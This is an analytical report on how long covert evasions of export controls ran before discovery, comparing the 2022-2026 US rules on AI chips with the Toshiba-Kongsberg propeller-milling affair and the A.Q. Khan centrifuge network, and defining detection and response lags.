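# How Long Covert Evasions of Technology Controls Lasted Before Discovery, and What That Implies for AI Chips

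## Technology controls, how they are evaded, and the dates that measure an evasion

An export control is a legal restriction on sending a technology to certain countries, buyers or uses without a licence. Most controls concern dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a milling machine can shape propellers for tankers or submarines, and a chip can train a chatbot or run a weapons simulation. To get a licence, an exporter tells a government office what the product is, who will receive it and how it will be used, and the office approves or refuses the sale. People who expect a refusal sometimes lie or don't apply. Governments have discovered some of these evasions within months and others only after more than a decade.

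### CoCom and the nuclear controls

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in 1950. The United States and its allies, seventeen countries by the end, used it to agree on lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial equipment that they would withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no inspectors. Its members set the lists by unanimous agreement, and each government licensed and policed its own exporters under its own law. When Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, the Japanese and Norwegian authorities, not the American ones, had power over the sellers. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994.

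Nuclear controls apply to both buyers and sellers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the declarations under a system called safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which governments formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, keeps lists of goods that its members will export only under certain conditions. Inspectors mostly see declared sites, however, and Iran built enrichment plants that it had not declared. Suppliers' rules bind only the countries that adopt and enforce them, and A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist whose network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, could buy and ship through countries that did neither.

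### The chip rules, October 2022 to December 2026

The controls on AI chips are mainly American. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, announced them on 7 October 2022. The chip restrictions took effect on 21 October, according to the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. They require a licence to send the most powerful computing chips, or machines containing them, to China. They also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because TSMC of Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's processors.

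The 2022 rule applied to chips that were fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing speed but had slower data links, and lawfully sold them to China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the parameters to close that route. According to Export Compliance Daily, the new test is based on total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 trigger the licence requirement, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 can also trigger it if their performance is high enough relative to their area.

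TPP also provides a way to add up different chips. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, has a TPP of about 2,400, so ten thousand H20s come to about 1,500 H100e. The unit is rough, since an H200 also counts as one H100e even though its larger, faster memory makes it better at running big models. Analysts who compare chips on memory or price get other conversions.

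The H20 was for a while the best chip that Chinese firms could legally buy. That changed after President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within those limits, though the MI325X only narrowly. The limits allow at most about 1.3 H100e per chip, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are far above that.

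The conditions limit shipments of a product to China to half of what has gone to customers in the United States, and they require an independent American laboratory to test the chips and the buyer to screen anyone who uses them remotely. Chinese-owned companies outside China still face a presumption of denial, even for the H200.

Beijing has since become as much of an obstacle as Washington. Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August 2026, as Stan reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October and stopped, without saying why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that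 around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Sales of $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 for each of those 600,000 chips, far below the price of an H200, so either Nvidia had not booked most of them as sales in that quarter or the count is too high. Licensed chips are not leakage, which means controlled computing capacity that reaches forbidden users despite the controls, but they could become leakage if an approved buyer passed them on. Tang and Tran expect American officials to have great difficulty checking that inside China.

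The newest change concerns American chips that Chinese companies have been renting in data centres outside China, mostly in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to supply data centres that they know will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100e, and states that the rule takes effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption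 for American-owned buyers. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government never enforced.

These rule changes complicate any count of evasions, because an evasion can only start once there is a control to break. A Chinese firm could buy H800s without a licence in early 2023 but not in 2024. The rules on renting chips are even less clear. The Bureau warned in May 2025 that supplying chips for some Chinese AI training could already require a licence, and Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about earlier rentals "significant but contestable".

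### What evasion schemes have in common

Licensing officers mostly see documents, so evading a control largely means producing documents that look right. Evaders rely on a few old methods. A false end user is a declared buyer who could lawfully receive the goods but will not keep them. An intermediary company buys from the manufacturer and hides the real customer. With third-country routing, the goods go first to a country where they raise no objection, then travel on to the forbidden destination under that country's customs service. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) found a similar combination in five American prosecutions, which involved companies that appeared legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia, and altered packaging.

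These arrangements delay discovery because the first export can look lawful. In one of the five cases, the export papers named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and prosecutors said that neither required a licence at the time, so an American customs officer reading the papers had no reason to stop the shipment. If the prosecutors are right, the violation came after that export.

Sellers may have better clues. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tells them to be suspicious of customers who bought no such chips before October 2022, orders with no known installation address, and data centres without the power or cooling to run what they have ordered. Several of these signs are present at the first order, so investigators can often use the seller's records to date the start of a scheme quite precisely,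 even years later. The date when the authorities first learned of a scheme is usually harder to establish. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, cases can begin with routine inspections of buyers, cargo detained at a port, or whistleblowers, and governments seldom publish the date of a tip.

### Four dates and three lags

An evasion scheme is one continuing secret effort by the same core people or organisation to get round a control. Four dates describe it:

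- **Start:** the first forbidden contract, shipment or construction.
- **First warning:** the day an authority able to act first received credible information about the scheme.
- **Public exposure:** the day the scheme became publicly known.
- **End:** the day the forbidden flow or activity stopped.

The detection lag is the time from an evasion's start to the first warning, and the response lag is the time from that warning to the evasion's end. The lifetime is the sum of the two.

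In an invented case, a trading company signs its first forbidden contract in March 2010. In September 2013 a former bookkeeper gives the customs service a credible account of the shipments. Officers watch and collect evidence until June 2016, when they arrest the directors and the shipments stop. The press first learns of the affair when the trial opens in February 2018.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
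|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | March 2010 | September 2013 | 3 years 6 months |
| Response lag | September 2013 | June 2016 | 2 years 9 months |
| Lifetime | March 2010 | June 2016 | 6 years 3 months |
| Start to public exposure | March 2010 | February 2018 | 7 years 11 months |

The time to discovery depends on whose discovery is counted. A reporter at the trial could correctly write that the scheme came to light after eight years, while the customs service could correctly say that it knew after three and a half. Anyone who used the reporter's figure to judge how well customs officers find smugglers would overestimate the time they took by a factor of more than two.

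The dates need not fall in this order. A journalist may find a scheme before any government does, in which case public exposure and first warning coincide. A scheme may also end before it is detected. Suppose the company had delivered everything its customer wanted and closed in June 2012, fifteen months before the bookkeeper spoke. The lifetime would then be two years and three months, the detection lag would still be three and a half years, and the response lag would be minus fifteen months. The lifetime would still equal the sum of the two lags. A list of "detected" cases would not distinguish this scheme from one that the authorities ended.

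These distinctions are central to the current American dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, promising at a hearing on 3 December 2026 to establish "who knew what and when they knew it". Nvidia's defence is that it did not know. *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told the company. But the date of first warning depends on when an authority knew, so Nvidia's knowledge does not set it. The Commerce Department's knowledge does, and so might that of the Singapore government, which has confirmed that it investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations.

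A government that knows about an evasion still has to act to stop it. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If that account is right, part of the response lag was a choice. Governments also wait to protect an informant or to build a case that will stand up in court. Procedure adds further delay. When a foreign government blocks an inspection of a buyer, the Bureau's 2022 policy allows 60 days before the Bureau puts the buyer on a warning list, and a further 60-day process before it imposes full restrictions.

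### Why lag matters for quantity

If the invented company had shipped a steady 200 H100e a month, it would have delivered 15,000 H100e in its 75 months, 8,400 of them before the bookkeeper spoke and 6,600 after. Steady flows are probably the exception, though, because smugglers who succeed tend to get larger orders and demand for AI chips has grown very fast. If the company's monthly shipments had doubled every year, about 86 per cent of the total would have moved during the response lag, while customs officers were watching. When shipments are growing, a year's delay in responding lets through far more chips than a year without detection at the start.

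This arithmetic suits chips better than it suits the older technologies. A buyer of centrifuge drawings has most of what matters on the day they arrive, and a navy needs only a few machine tools to make quieter propellers, so in those cases even a short detection lag may be too long. Computing power accumulates chip by chip, so stopping a scheme halfway keeps the other half of the chips from reaching prohibited buyers. Chips already smuggled keep working after the end date, though they become less valuable as newer ones come out.

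The chip controls took effect only in October 2022, so no scheme against them can yet have lasted much more than four years, while schemes against CoCom and the nuclear rules had decades to run. A short average lifetime among the known chip cases could mean that the authorities discover schemes quickly, or that the slow cases have not surfaced yet, a bias known as truncation.

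## Official inquiries into Toshiba-Kongsberg and other Cold War diversions

The best-documented evasion of CoCom's rules is the sale of propeller-milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard by Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk of Norway. Police in both countries, a Tokyo court, the CIA and Toshiba's own lawyers examined the sale, so most of the dates appear in at least two accounts. The accounts mostly agree on these dates to within a few months. They disagree more about how the authorities found out and how much harm the machines did.

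### The sale

A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool, and its axes are the separate directions in which the tool or the workpiece can move. Quiet submarine propellers have strongly twisted blades, and cutting them accurately requires moving several axes at once under computer control. According to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, the only controllers CoCom's members could sell the Soviet bloc were ones that moved two axes at a time and that the user could not reprogram.

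Toshiba Machine could build machines with nine axes. Toshiba Corporation owned just over half of the company, according to the Tokyo District Court's judgment in the later criminal case, *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988). The judgment also says that Toshiba Machine had been selling to the Soviet Union and Romania since 1975 to replace orders lost after the oil shock. Kongsberg, a state-owned arms maker, built the controllers. Its data division had rarely made a profit and was trying to avoid closure in the early 1980s.

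Tekmashimport, the Soviet agency that bought foreign machinery, first approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office, which brought in Toshiba Machine. Wicken dates the approach to autumn 1979, while *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989), a law-review comment that relies heavily on press reports, dates it to early 1980. Wako Koeki's business with Vietnam had already drawn the attention of Japanese export inspectors, so the much larger trading house C. Itoh took over as exporter. The Soviet side asked for Kongsberg controllers and for equipment more advanced than CoCom allowed. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis machines, each two storeys high, for about $17 million. Kongsberg signed its own contract, worth about $2 million, on 24 April.

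Both companies then lied to their licensing offices. Wrubel writes that on 19 May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) to export a different, two-axis model to a civilian electricity utility in Leningrad. MITI certified in August that the machine needed no export approval, according to *Japan Export Control Violation Cases* (Hamamoto 2026), an article from a Japanese company that sells export-compliance software. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that it was supplying the controller it made specially for Eastern Europe. Customs officers in both countries lacked the means to physically check equipment like this, so both governments relied on the sellers' paperwork.

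The shipping dates are less certain than the contract date. Hamamoto gives December 1982 to June 1983. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, which summarises the findings of Toshiba's lawyers, gives 1983, and Wicken has deliveries running into the first half of 1984. The year is fairly certain, but only Hamamoto gives the month of the first shipment. In Leningrad, Kongsberg employees refitted the machines for nine-axis work.

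King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) dates another illicit sale by Toshiba Machine, this time without Kongsberg, to April 1983. The company sold four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million, describing them as drilling machines, and all four were running by late 1984. Meanwhile, Soviet engineers had found faults in the larger machines, so Toshiba Machine shipped twelve cutter heads from Yokohama on 20 June 1984. It also sent revised software to Moscow, where one of the conspirators handed it to a shipyard employee around 6 July, the last forbidden delivery that the court dated.

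### From the letter to the police raids

Kazuo Kumagai, Wako Koeki's man in Moscow, had handled the software. Wako Koeki later dismissed him, and he allegedly threatened to expose the sale unless Toshiba paid him. In December 1985 he wrote to CoCom in Paris. According to Hamamoto, the letter reached MITI through the Foreign Ministry, and MITI officials interviewed the people involved ten times. In March 1986 MITI told other ministries that it had found "no clear grounds for suspecting illegal exports". The Tokyo judges found that the inquiry had failed because everyone involved in the sale had agreed, after Kumagai's disclosure, to destroy the documents and send MITI a false report.

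Wrubel writes that Pentagon officials gave a different account of the discovery, maintaining that they had worked it out from a series of clues and not from a letter. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's in-house journal by an analyst who worked on the affair, dates the first American intelligence to early or mid-1986. American officials took it to the Japanese government, which denied everything. When Fred Iklé, the under secretary of defense, arrived with better evidence in December 1986, the Japanese government issued another denial based on information from Toshiba.

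These accounts are compatible, since the letter could have reached Tokyo before American analysts had drawn their own conclusions. Wicken also notes that the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, later wrote to Japan's prime minister that the Japanese authorities had known of the case in 1985. December 1985 is therefore the best date for the first warning. Wrubel cites a Japanese newspaper report that a MITI official had advised Toshiba Machine on how to get around CoCom's rules. If the report is true and the official understood what the advice was for, someone in the ministry knew almost from the start. The judges, though, described MITI's officials as victims of the deception who assumed that applicants told the truth.

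Norway learned of the diversion more than a year after Japan did. American delegates told the Norwegians about Kongsberg at a CoCom meeting on 26 and 27 January 1987, and the prosecutor general ordered an investigation on 27 February. Norwegian officials were sceptical at first because, as Johan Jørgen Holst, the defence minister, told the *Washington Post*, earlier American accusations against Norwegian companies had not held up.

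The affair became public that March. On 12 March Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress that two companies had gravely damaged American security. The *Washington Times* then named the companies, on 20 March according to the *Christian Science Monitor*. Wrubel dates the disclosure to a Detroit newspaper report on 27 April, but that is too late, given the earlier *Washington Times* story.

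The authorities then moved quickly, according to the chronologies for each country in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). On 30 April 1987 Japanese police raided 14 Toshiba Machine offices and homes and took away two roomfuls of evidence. On 15 May the government barred the company from all trade with the Soviet bloc, including spare parts and servicing, for a year starting on 22 May. Norway charged Kongsberg's sales manager, Bernard Green, on 28 April. A day later it announced the closure of the trading subsidiary involved, and Kongsberg stopped supporting equipment it had already delivered. MITI's ten interviews in 1986 had produced nothing, but the police had search powers, and by then the government wanted an answer.

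### The lags

The duration of this case depends on which events mark its start and end. The definition used here starts with the contract of April 1981, but someone studying the hardware might count from the first shipment, and someone studying Soviet planning might count from the approach. The end is also debatable. The last dated delivery was in July 1984, but Toshiba Machine had promised five years of service and spare parts, and the ban on those took effect only in May 1987.

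| Start | Detection lag (to December 1985) | Lifetime, ending July 1984 | Lifetime, ending May 1987 | Start to public exposure (March 1987) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet approach, autumn 1979 | about 6 years 2 months | about 4 years 9 months | about 7 years 7 months | about 7 years 5 months |
| Contract, April 1981 | 4 years 8 months | 3 years 3 months | 6 years 1 month | 5 years 11 months |
| First shipment, December 1982 | 3 years | 1 year 7 months | 4 years 5 months | 4 years 3 months |

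The response lag does not depend on when the scheme began. It is minus 17 months if the scheme ended with the software delivery and plus 17 months if it ended with the ban. The negative figure better describes the goods themselves, because the shipyard had received everything it ordered before Kumagai wrote his letter, and no authority had stopped any of the machines. Norway heard of the scheme in January 1987, a detection lag of 5 years and 9 months from the contract, and Kongsberg's support for the machines ended three months later.

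MITI's failure in 1986 therefore let no more machines through, but prosecutors lost most of their case because of it. Japanese law gave them three years to bring charges. If the last nine-axis machine left in June 1983, the time limit for charging that shipment ran out in June 1986, three months after MITI reported that it had found nothing. Prosecutors indicted the company on 15 June 1987, five days before the third anniversary of the cutter-head shipment. They could charge only that shipment and the software, together worth about 24 million yen, compared with 4,125 million yen for the nine-axis machines.

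On 22 March 1988 the court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen (about $15,700, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*) and gave two executives suspended sentences of ten months and one year. The judges nonetheless described the machine sale in some detail because they said they could not separate it from the charges. If Toshiba Machine had not sent parts in the summer of 1984, there might have been no trial, and so no judgment to take the dates from.

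### What the Norwegian police found in Kongsberg's files

Norway's prosecutors had even less time. Breaking CoCom's rules was not in itself a crime there, and the two-year limit for prosecuting export offences expired on 4 June 1987. Green faced a charge of giving false information to the trade ministry. In mid-June the investigators announced that they had finished and had charged one of the eight people they investigated.

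Members of the US Congress were furious and proposed sanctions on Kongsberg and compensation from Norway. Prime Minister Gro Harlem Brundtland wrote to President Reagan that the police would examine all of Kongsberg's exports to Eastern Europe. The police collected 10,000 pages of company records and reported on 13 October 1987. They concluded that Kongsberg had broken CoCom's rules in selling 112 of the 141 controllers it had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, which covered the report's release in Washington, gives 140 devices between 1974 and 1984. Most of the devices went first to companies in other European countries, which fitted them to their own machines and re-exported them.

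Wicken breaks down the sales behind the police total of 112. Between 1974 and 1976 Kongsberg sold 32 programmable controllers, many of them fitted to French milling machines for ship propellers and turbine blades. CoCom's members disagreed about whether the rules covered these, and the police wrote that Kongsberg could not be blamed for them. After a CoCom meeting settled the matter in 1976, Kongsberg developed a restricted model for the East and sold 91 units for ordinary work. Of these, 29 controlled two axes and were legal, 55 controlled three, and 7 controlled four. Western governments routinely licensed three-axis controllers when a seller asked, but Kongsberg had not asked. Subtracting the 29 legal controllers from 141 leaves 112, so the total seems to include the 32 for which the police did not blame the company.

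Wicken considers 17 controllers the serious cases. Three were programmable units for a plant at Volgodonsk, delivered from 1978 along with a repair shop that may have let Soviet engineers upgrade other controllers. Kongsberg had agreed to that deal in 1975 or 1976, before the rules became clear, and probably feared losing the whole order if it withheld any part of it. The other 14, under contracts from the early 1980s, were ten five-axis controllers for machines made by the French company Forest Line and the four nine-axis controllers for Toshiba Machine.

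Counting from Volgodonsk, Kongsberg's evasions began in 1978, and the Norwegian authorities first heard of any of them in January 1987, about nine years later. Counting from 1974 would make the lag nearly thirteen years, but that overstates it, because the French sales had come up at CoCom in 1976. Either lag is much longer than the 5 years and 9 months for the Toshiba contract alone. The older sales came to light only because the Toshiba sale had been discovered and Norway wanted to head off American sanctions. If the police had stopped investigating in June, only the Toshiba sale would be on record.

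### How much quieter the submarines became

The dispute over damage affects how serious a lag of several years was. Navies find submarines mostly by listening for them, and American officials said that the machines had made Soviet propellers much harder to hear. The figure given in Congress was a cut in noise to one-twentieth of the earlier level. Wrubel cites a Pentagon official's estimate that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare to make up for it. King's College London found estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range so wide that it seems unlikely anyone had measured the loss.

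The timing weakens the strong version of the claim that the machines made Soviet submarines quieter. The first two machines were in place by December 1983. Norway's chief of defence listed several new classes of quieter submarine, but one of them, the Oscar, dates from 1981. Soviet submarines had been getting steadily quieter since the late 1960s. Wicken quotes a claim from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that many small changes had halved their noise every three years. At that rate, a twentyfold reduction takes about thirteen years, roughly the time between the late 1960s and Toshiba's first shipment. The US Navy secretary, John Lehman, blamed much of the quieting on John Walker, a navy warrant officer whose spy ring had supplied the Soviet Union with secrets for 17 years.

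Toshiba replied that the Soviets already had similar tools. Its employees reported seeing French Forest Line machines in the Leningrad plant in 1983, one cutting a very twisted propeller. An unnamed American official answered in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* that the French machines had been there earlier, but the submarines grew quiet only after Toshiba's arrived. Norwegian police found that Kongsberg controllers for five-axis milling had gone to the same shipyard in the mid-1970s, which gives Toshiba's reply some support. According to Hamamoto, in March 1988 the Japanese parliament discussed a letter in which a US assistant secretary of defense wrote that quiet Soviet propellers predated Toshiba Machine's first forbidden shipment by three years. Japan's trade minister replied that the assistant secretary had neither addressed nor denied a causal link.

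The account that Norwegian officials and researchers favoured is the most convincing. Soviet workers could already finish quiet propellers by hand, as American yards largely still did, but the work was slow. The Soviet navy had about 300 submarines to equip, so the machines probably helped mainly by speeding up production. That would still be a real military loss, but a much smaller one than giving the navy propellers it could not otherwise make.

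Discovering the scheme earlier could have prevented deliveries only before the summer of 1984, by which time the shipyard had all eight machines. If MITI had checked a machine at the dock in December 1982, the shipyard might have got none of them. After the last delivery, the authorities could only cut off parts and service.

### Smaller cases, and cases that nobody proved

The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair led Japan to look for other cases. The Christian Science Monitor's *Special Japanese team probes illegal technology transfers* describes a MITI team, formed in July 1987, that searched old records for illegal exports, particularly by small trading firms. The team's work first led to charges against two firms over sales of electronic equipment to China. A list of Japanese penalties in the National Academies' *Punishment of Foreign Exchange Law COCOM-related Export Violations* may include one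 of these cases. Between August and November 1986, the trading company Shinsei Koeki sent memory boards worth 17.6 million yen to China, labelled as the personal belongings of staff on business trips. In 1988 the company was fined 200,000 yen and barred from exporting for one month. If MITI's team found this case, the shipments had ended at least eight months before the ministry learned of them, so the response lag was negative here too.

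After the United States tightened its controls in 1982, Wicken writes, the authorities uncovered 2,851 attempts at illegal high-technology sales in a little over two years, worth $177 million in total, or about $62,000 each on average. Toshiba Machine's first contract was worth more than 270 times that average, and it went through on a certificate from the ministry. Wicken also notes that the sale lacked the usual warning signs. Most known offenders were small firms that shipped through third countries for personal profit, whereas here two respected manufacturers sold directly to the customer for ordinary commercial reasons.

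Other leads produced no public results. Machines Lourdes Françaises, the group that had absorbed Forest Line, said in 1987 that any irregular sale could only have involved equipment from the 1970s. But Kongsberg agreed in the early 1980s to supply ten five-axis controllers for Forest Line machines, which suggests otherwise. Staff of the US Senate's foreign relations committee pressed France, Italy, West Germany, Britain and Japan to investigate their own companies. Japan, like Norway, was under threat of sanctions, and MITI was already rechecking old exports. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Toshiba's lawyers pointed out that the United States had not singled out British, French or German sellers of strategic equipment in the same way.

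In August 1987, CIA analysts told the White House and the State Department that they had strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, had been passing microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Pentagon's intelligence agency reached the same conclusion. That autumn Tokyo promised an investigation and denied any wrongdoing, and Colin Powell reportedly left a briefing worried that the evidence was thin. If the analysts were right, the scheme ran for about eight years before the first warning, longer than the propeller sale on any reasonable count. No court or police force settled the question, so it cannot go into a table of dated cases. If the evidence was sound, leaving it out will make the average lag too short.

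Official inquiries can produce better dates than any other source. The Tokyo judges could name the wharf and the day the cutter heads left, and the Norwegian police could count controllers by the number of axes. But these inquiries began only after someone had complained, and they went only as far back as political pressure required. Wrubel repeats an estimate from *Time* magazine that the Soviet Union illicitly obtained 30,000 pieces of high-technology equipment between the late 1970s and 1985. Even if all 112 of Kongsberg's forbidden controllers belong in that total, they make up less than half of one per cent of it.

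## Intelligence records on the A.Q. Khan network

The Khan network sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya between about 1987 and 2003. No court ever tried Khan for these sales, so they lack the exact dates that the Tokyo judgment gave for Toshiba Machine's last shipments. The dates come instead from intelligence agencies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and officials and smugglers who had reasons to slant their accounts. These sources agree fairly well on when the network delivered its goods, but they differ by more than ten years on when Western governments knew, so the detection lag could be anywhere from two to thirteen years.

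### From buying to selling

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Khan learned the technology in the Netherlands. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, records that he joined a Dutch centrifuge subcontractor in May 1972 and left suddenly for Pakistan in December 1975, taking copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. In July 1976 Pakistan's prime minister gave him control of the country's enrichment work. Pakistani diplomats in Europe bought parts from suppliers he knew, and his laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978.

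The laboratory's first centrifuge, the P-1, had an aluminium rotor. Its successor, the P-2, had a stronger steel rotor and could spin about twice as fast. As Pakistan moved to the P-2, Khan was left with surplus P-1 parts, and Laufer reports that in the mid-1980s he also began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan's programme required. He advertised too. According to the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?*, his scientists published papers on centrifuge design from the late 1980s, and the laboratory handed out brochures at arms fairs. The middlemen who had supplied Pakistan now supplied Khan's customers. Their hub was Dubai, where B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, ran a computer company.

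The lags below cover only the network's exports, not its purchasing for Pakistan. Someone could know that Pakistan was buying parts without knowing that Iran was, and the purchasing for Pakistan seems to have continued after the exports ended. Because the same people did both, they could also be counted as a single scheme that began in 1975. The detection lag would then be zero, since Dutch intelligence was already watching Khan.

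### Iran, North Korea and Libya

Iran was the first known buyer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2007) reports that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister about acquiring centrifuges on 28 February 1987. The prime minister endorsed the letter on 5 March. Iran has stated that the network delivered drawings and some parts of two dismantled P-1 machines that year. According to Dawn (2005), citing the *Washington Post*, the meeting that led to the network's offer took place in a Dubai office. The network made a new offer in 1993 and delivered more P-1 equipment between 1994 and 1996. Many of these parts were of poor quality, and in 1996 the network gave Iran a set of P-2 drawings as compensation. This was the last delivery to Iran with a firm date.

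Albright and Hinderstein estimate in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the mid-1990s deliveries to Iran included 500 centrifuges, enough to make about a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for a bomb each year. The designs mattered more because Iran could use them to build its own centrifuges.

The dates for North Korea are the least certain. TIME's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* cites Pakistani investigators who dated Khan's first contact to 1993. Laufer puts the first nuclear transfers at around 1997 but calls the date highly uncertain. Pakistan was buying North Korean missiles and ran short of foreign currency in 1996, so it may have traded centrifuge technology for them. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, estimates that North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Pakistan says the transfers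 stopped in 2001, while other estimates run to 2003.

Libya is the best-documented customer, because it gave up its equipment and let inspectors question its scientists. Even so, it changed its story. Libya first dated its dealings with Khan to 1995. Crail, in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, explains that members of the network then gave inspectors information that did not fit, and Libya issued a new chronology. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) sets out the revised dates:

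- **January 1984:** Khan offered centrifuge technology, and Libya declined.
- **1989 to 1991:** Libya bought P-1 information, which it later considered poor value.
- **1997:** After renewing contact in 1995, Libya received 20 assembled P-1 machines and parts for 200 more.
- **September 2000:** It received two P-2 machines and then ordered 5,000, later raised to 10,000.
- **Late 2001 or early 2002:** It received documents on designing and manufacturing a nuclear weapon.
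- **December 2002:** P-2 parts began to arrive in large quantities, though never the rotating ones.

Each P-2 has about a hundred different components, so the full order came to roughly a million parts. The network could not fill it from Pakistani surplus and had to commission workshops in Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa and elsewhere. This gave foreign agencies many more people to watch.

### What Western agencies knew

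The early intelligence on Khan concerned Pakistan's imports. Dutch intelligence began to monitor him soon after he started work in 1972, because he asked about matters outside his own projects. Laufer reports that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, so that they could keep watching him. In 1978 a British company's sale of electronics to Pakistan set off investigations that pointed to Khan, and President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979.

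American agencies learned of the exports later and in pieces. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005) cites two anonymous former American officials who had read the intelligence reports and recalled that the CIA learned in 1989 that Khan was sending centrifuge designs and parts to Iran. Robert Einhorn remembered reading about the Iranian link when he joined the State Department's non-proliferation bureau in 1991. In late 1998 American agencies found evidence of the North Korean trade. Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott raised it with Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, in January 1999, and Sharif replied that nothing nuclear was taking place.

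A British government commission later published a timeline of the intelligence on Libya, which the Los Angeles Times checked with two American officials. By April 2000 the agencies had evidence that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By September they knew of mass production, and by March 2002 they had traced the network's base to Dubai and its factories to Malaysia. *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a 2005 report by an American presidential commission, also dates the discovery of the shipments to Libya to 2000.

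| Exports | Start | First warning | End | Detection lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Iran | 1987 | 1989 | 1996 | about 2 years | about 7 years |
| To North Korea | about 1997 | late 1998 | 2001 to 2003 | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 5 years |
| To Libya | 1997 | April 2000 | December 2003 | about 3 years | 3 years 8 months |
| All, if agencies missed them until 2000 | 1987 | April 2000 | February 2004 | about 13 years | 3 years 10 months |
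| All, if the 1989 reports count | 1987 | 1989 | February 2004 | about 2 years | 14 to 15 years |

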